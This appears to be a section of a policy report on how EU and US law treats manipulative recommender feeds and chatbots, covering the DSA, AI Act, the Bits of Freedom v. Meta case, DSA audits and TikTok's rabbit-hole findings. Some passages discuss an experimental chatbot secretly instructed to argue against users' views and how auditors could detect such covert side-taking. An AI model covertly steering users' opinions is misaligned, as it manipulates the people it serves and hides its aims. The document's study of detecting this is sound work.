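The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, sets most of the rules for feeds. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems more generally, and Regulation 2024/900 covers political advertising.

| Rule | What it bans or requires | What it turns on |
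|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Bans platform interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair free and informed decisions | Effect on the user's choice |
| Article 27 | Platforms must state the main ranking criteria in their terms and, if they offer several ranking options, make it easy to switch | Hidden criteria |
| Articles 34 and 35 | The largest platforms must assess the risks of their design, including their recommenders, and reduce them | Harm |
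| Article 38 | The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender without profiling | Use of personal data |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans certain manipulative, deceptive or subliminal techniques | Technique, distorted decision and significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Hidden identity |
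| Regulation 2024/900 | Political advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor | Payment or political purpose |

Profiling means automatically using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. A feed without profiling can still steer people. For example, one that shows everyone the most popular posts may favour angry ones. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that Article 38 also covers advertisements, so users of the largest platforms should be able to turn off ads based on profiling.

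Disclosure under Article 27 helps only if it is accurate. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the explanations TikTok attached to individual videos. For accounts that had never commented, TikTok explained 34% of the videos with "You commented on similar videos".

Article 5 of the AI Act comes closest to a ban on manipulation. It applies to techniques that work beyond a person's awareness or are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The technique must seriously distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The distortion can be the system's "objective" or its "effect", and according to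 the Act's preamble, nobody has to have intended the harm. This matters for recommenders that learn to change their users without anyone planning it, though a company could argue that such a system isn't "purposefully" manipulative because it has no purpose.

The harm condition excludes many cases of manipulation. If a company secretly instructed its chat assistant to argue against users' views on universal basic income, as the researchers did in the eight-week experiment, the influence would be hidden and deliberate, and therefore manipulation in Susser and colleagues' sense. But a tiny shift in opinion about one policy is hard to describe as significant harm. Article 50 would require the company to tell users only that the assistant is an AI, which nearly all of them already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the political advertising rules don't govern chatbots. The Digital Services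 Act's rules for recommenders apply to platforms that publish what their users post, and a private conversation with an assistant doesn't obviously fit that description. A chatbot with hidden instructions to change users' political views could therefore fall outside all the rules in the table.

Disclosure rules do nothing for Marianne, the Twitter user who grows more resentful although she knows her feed favours emotional posts, because little is hidden from her. Articles 34 and 35 could still help, because they cover harms such as damage to public debate or mental health, whether or not anyone hid or intended them. But these articles deal with risks across a whole platform and give Marianne no right to a feed that leaves her less resentful.

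Article 27 requires a marketplace where other businesses sell products to state the main criteria its recommender uses to rank them. A shop that sells only its own stock is exempt because it doesn't count as a platform. Older consumer law bans hiding paid placement in search results. None of these rules prohibits changing people's tastes in itself. They therefore don't ban the meat app, but they also allow a feed to slowly make its users easier to please, as long as it doesn't deceive them or cause the kinds of harm the law lists.

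### A feed choice that wouldn't stay chosen

Facebook and Instagram offer a feed without profiling, but users who chose it were back in the usual feed when they reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this, and on 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in its favour. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the court held that making people choose again each time caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy, which made it a deceptive design under Article 25. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent.

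Bits of Freedom didn't have to show that the usual feed had harmed anyone or changed anyone's opinions. That makes Article 25 much easier to apply than a ban that requires proof of harm.

Meta appealed but later withdrew most of its appeal, according to Kienhuis Legal's *National application of the DSA in dispute against Meta*. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) reports that Meta changed the design for Dutch users in January 2026. In March, the appeal court ruled for Bits of Freedom and raised the maximum penalty for not complying from €5 million to €10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*. The penalty is meant to make Meta comply, and Meta has not had to pay it.

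The victory had limits. EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, from a European network of digital rights groups, says that the ruling formally applies only in the Netherlands. Users who left the profiled feed also lost direct access to features such as their messages, which can be inconvenient enough to make people switch back. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the court didn't decide whether this loss of access was also a deceptive design, because Bits of Freedom hadn't asked for a specific order about it.

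### What the official auditors checked

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year. Solarova and colleagues studied four of the first reports, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

EY wrote that Facebook's choice of recommender was "directly and easily accessible", and its report on Instagram was nearly identical. Just over a year after the period EY examined, the Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option without profiling directly and easily accessible. (The European Audiovisual Observatory describes this part of the ruling as a recommendation, but Kienhuis Legal calls it an order.) Meta might have changed its design in between, but an auditor who opens the app once and finds the option would also not notice if a user's selection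 disappeared overnight.

EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options influenced them, but didn't say by how much. KPMG said it could not get enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's options had worked properly throughout the period. Solarova and colleagues note that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted what it couldn't check, while the other platforms got positive ones on evidence that was not obviously better. Platforms also choose and pay their auditors, so a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

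These methods come from financial auditing, where a control that works now will usually keep working, but a recommender keeps learning and its owner keeps changing it. Solarova and colleagues suggest adding tests with simulated users, like those of Kaplan and colleagues, which measure what the system shows instead of checking whether a setting exists.

### TikTok's rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law by failing to assess and reduce the "rabbit hole" effect of its main feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes people seeing endless videos about sadness, isolation or body image because they had watched similar ones before. Martin reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately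 looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, since the alleged harm comes from repetition. One official said investigators hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm.

TikTok's main defence against repetition is "dispersion", which breaks up runs of similar videos. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok assessed this defence in its 2025 risk report. TikTok rated the remaining risk as "Medium", based partly on how many rule-breaking videos about self-harm and dangerous challenges it had removed. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so the number of removals can't be used to judge whether dispersion works. TikTok also didn't say how much repetition it tolerates, and it measured its user controls by how many people used them, not by how the controls changed the feed.

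TikTok may have better evidence internally. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, that said the company had made changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. Comparing that group with everyone else is the best way to find out whether the changes work. But withholding them left millions of people without a protection that TikTok had reason to think they needed, and US senators demanded answers about this in August 2026.

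TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The findings are not final, and TikTok can still challenge the evidence. The same is true of a February 2026 finding about infinite scroll, autoplay and other features that the Commission considers addictive. The Commission again judged TikTok's own tools ineffective. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*, users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parental controls took time and skill to set up. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual global turnover.

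The Commission wants TikTok's recommender to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would forbid platforms from basing recommendations to children solely on engagement. Relying on explicit feedback fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that explicit rejection usually worked better than skipping. But it wouldn't remove every incentive to steer, since a system can also learn to influence what people say they want.

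The Commission has also opened proceedings against the shopping platform Temu. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists the issues in the case, which include addictive design, poor disclosure of how Temu's product recommender works and failure to give researchers access to data.

### The American approach

The United States has no federal law like the Digital Services Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under a much older law. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to do wrong under either test. It would have a straightforward case against a shop that promised unbiased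 recommendations and sold places in the list. A case against a feed that makes people angrier would be less straightforward if the company had promised nothing about it.

Free speech law also limits what American legislators can require. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts according to its own standards, because this is a form of expression. The Court expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. A company may therefore have stronger legal protection for a feed that promotes its owner's opinions than for one that shows people whatever keeps them watching.

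Much of the action therefore comes from individual states. TikTok recently settled a case with Alabama, but Commission officials told reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

### Five design rules and how good the evidence is

A company that wanted to avoid manipulating people could do more than the law requires. These rules would help, but the evidence for some is much better than for others. "Strong" means that experiments on people directly support the rule, "moderate" means that good evidence supports part of it, and "weak" means that the case for it rests mainly on analogy or principle.

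The rule that a system should state its aim has strong support for chatbots that argue, since disclosing a chatbot's aim roughly halved its influence. The support is weak for feeds and product lists, because people who know about a default or a ranking often follow it anyway. The rule makes people more careful but doesn't necessarily make them more trusting, so a company shouldn't adopt it in the hope of being liked. Outsiders also need to be able to check the stated aim.

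Companies should keep paid items apart from ordinary advice. The evidence of a problem is strong, since many people mistook advertisements in a chatbot's answers for ordinary advice. The evidence for the remedy is only moderate, because labels inside the answer did little in the chatbot experiments. That is a reason to try putting advertisements outside the answer and letting no sponsor influence it, but none of the experiments tested this. The rule should also cover the company's own products. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites research showing that Amazon's recommenders favoured its private-label goods over comparable ones from other sellers. In such a case nobody has paid for placement, so there may be nothing to label as an advertisement.

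Platforms should give users an effective way to turn off the recommendation algorithm. The TikTok audit and the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram provide strong evidence that doing so changes what people see. The chronological feeds also reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, which gives companies a reason to hide the option. There is much less evidence that turning off the algorithm reverses its earlier effects. On X, people who switched it off still followed the accounts they had found through it, so a better option would also offer to unfollow those accounts. It should also remember the user's choice and keep their messages in the same place.

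A rule against assistants raising persuasive topics unasked has moderate support at best. In the eight-week experiment, unprompted arguments made people slightly less willing to go on using the assistant but hardly changed their views. One-sided answers on a subject already under discussion had more effect. The rule wouldn't cover such answers, so it needs a second rule against secretly taking a side on topics the user raises. The first rule also needs exceptions. For example, a health app should mention a dangerous drug interaction even if nobody asked.

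There is strong evidence that letting outsiders audit outputs helps find problems, but only weak evidence that it helps fix them. Kaplan and colleagues measured what TikTok's button did, which KPMG had not managed to establish even with the company's cooperation. But they had to bypass the app's security protections, and TikTok could block that method at any time. Companies could instead provide test accounts and a stable way to collect what those accounts are shown.

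For chatbots, an audit can be fairly cheap. The assistant in the eight-week experiment raised universal basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If an auditor held similar conversations and each had that chance of including a mention, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one would be:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.034) ≈ 87

One mention would prove little, because an honest assistant might also bring up the subject. The auditor would need many conversations, with simulated users who held opposite views, to find out whether the assistant always argued against them. The auditor would also have to suspect the right topic, or have a program search thousands of replies for any subject on which the assistant's answers changed with the user's opinions. This audit could show that an assistant takes sides, but not whether it changes anyone's mind.
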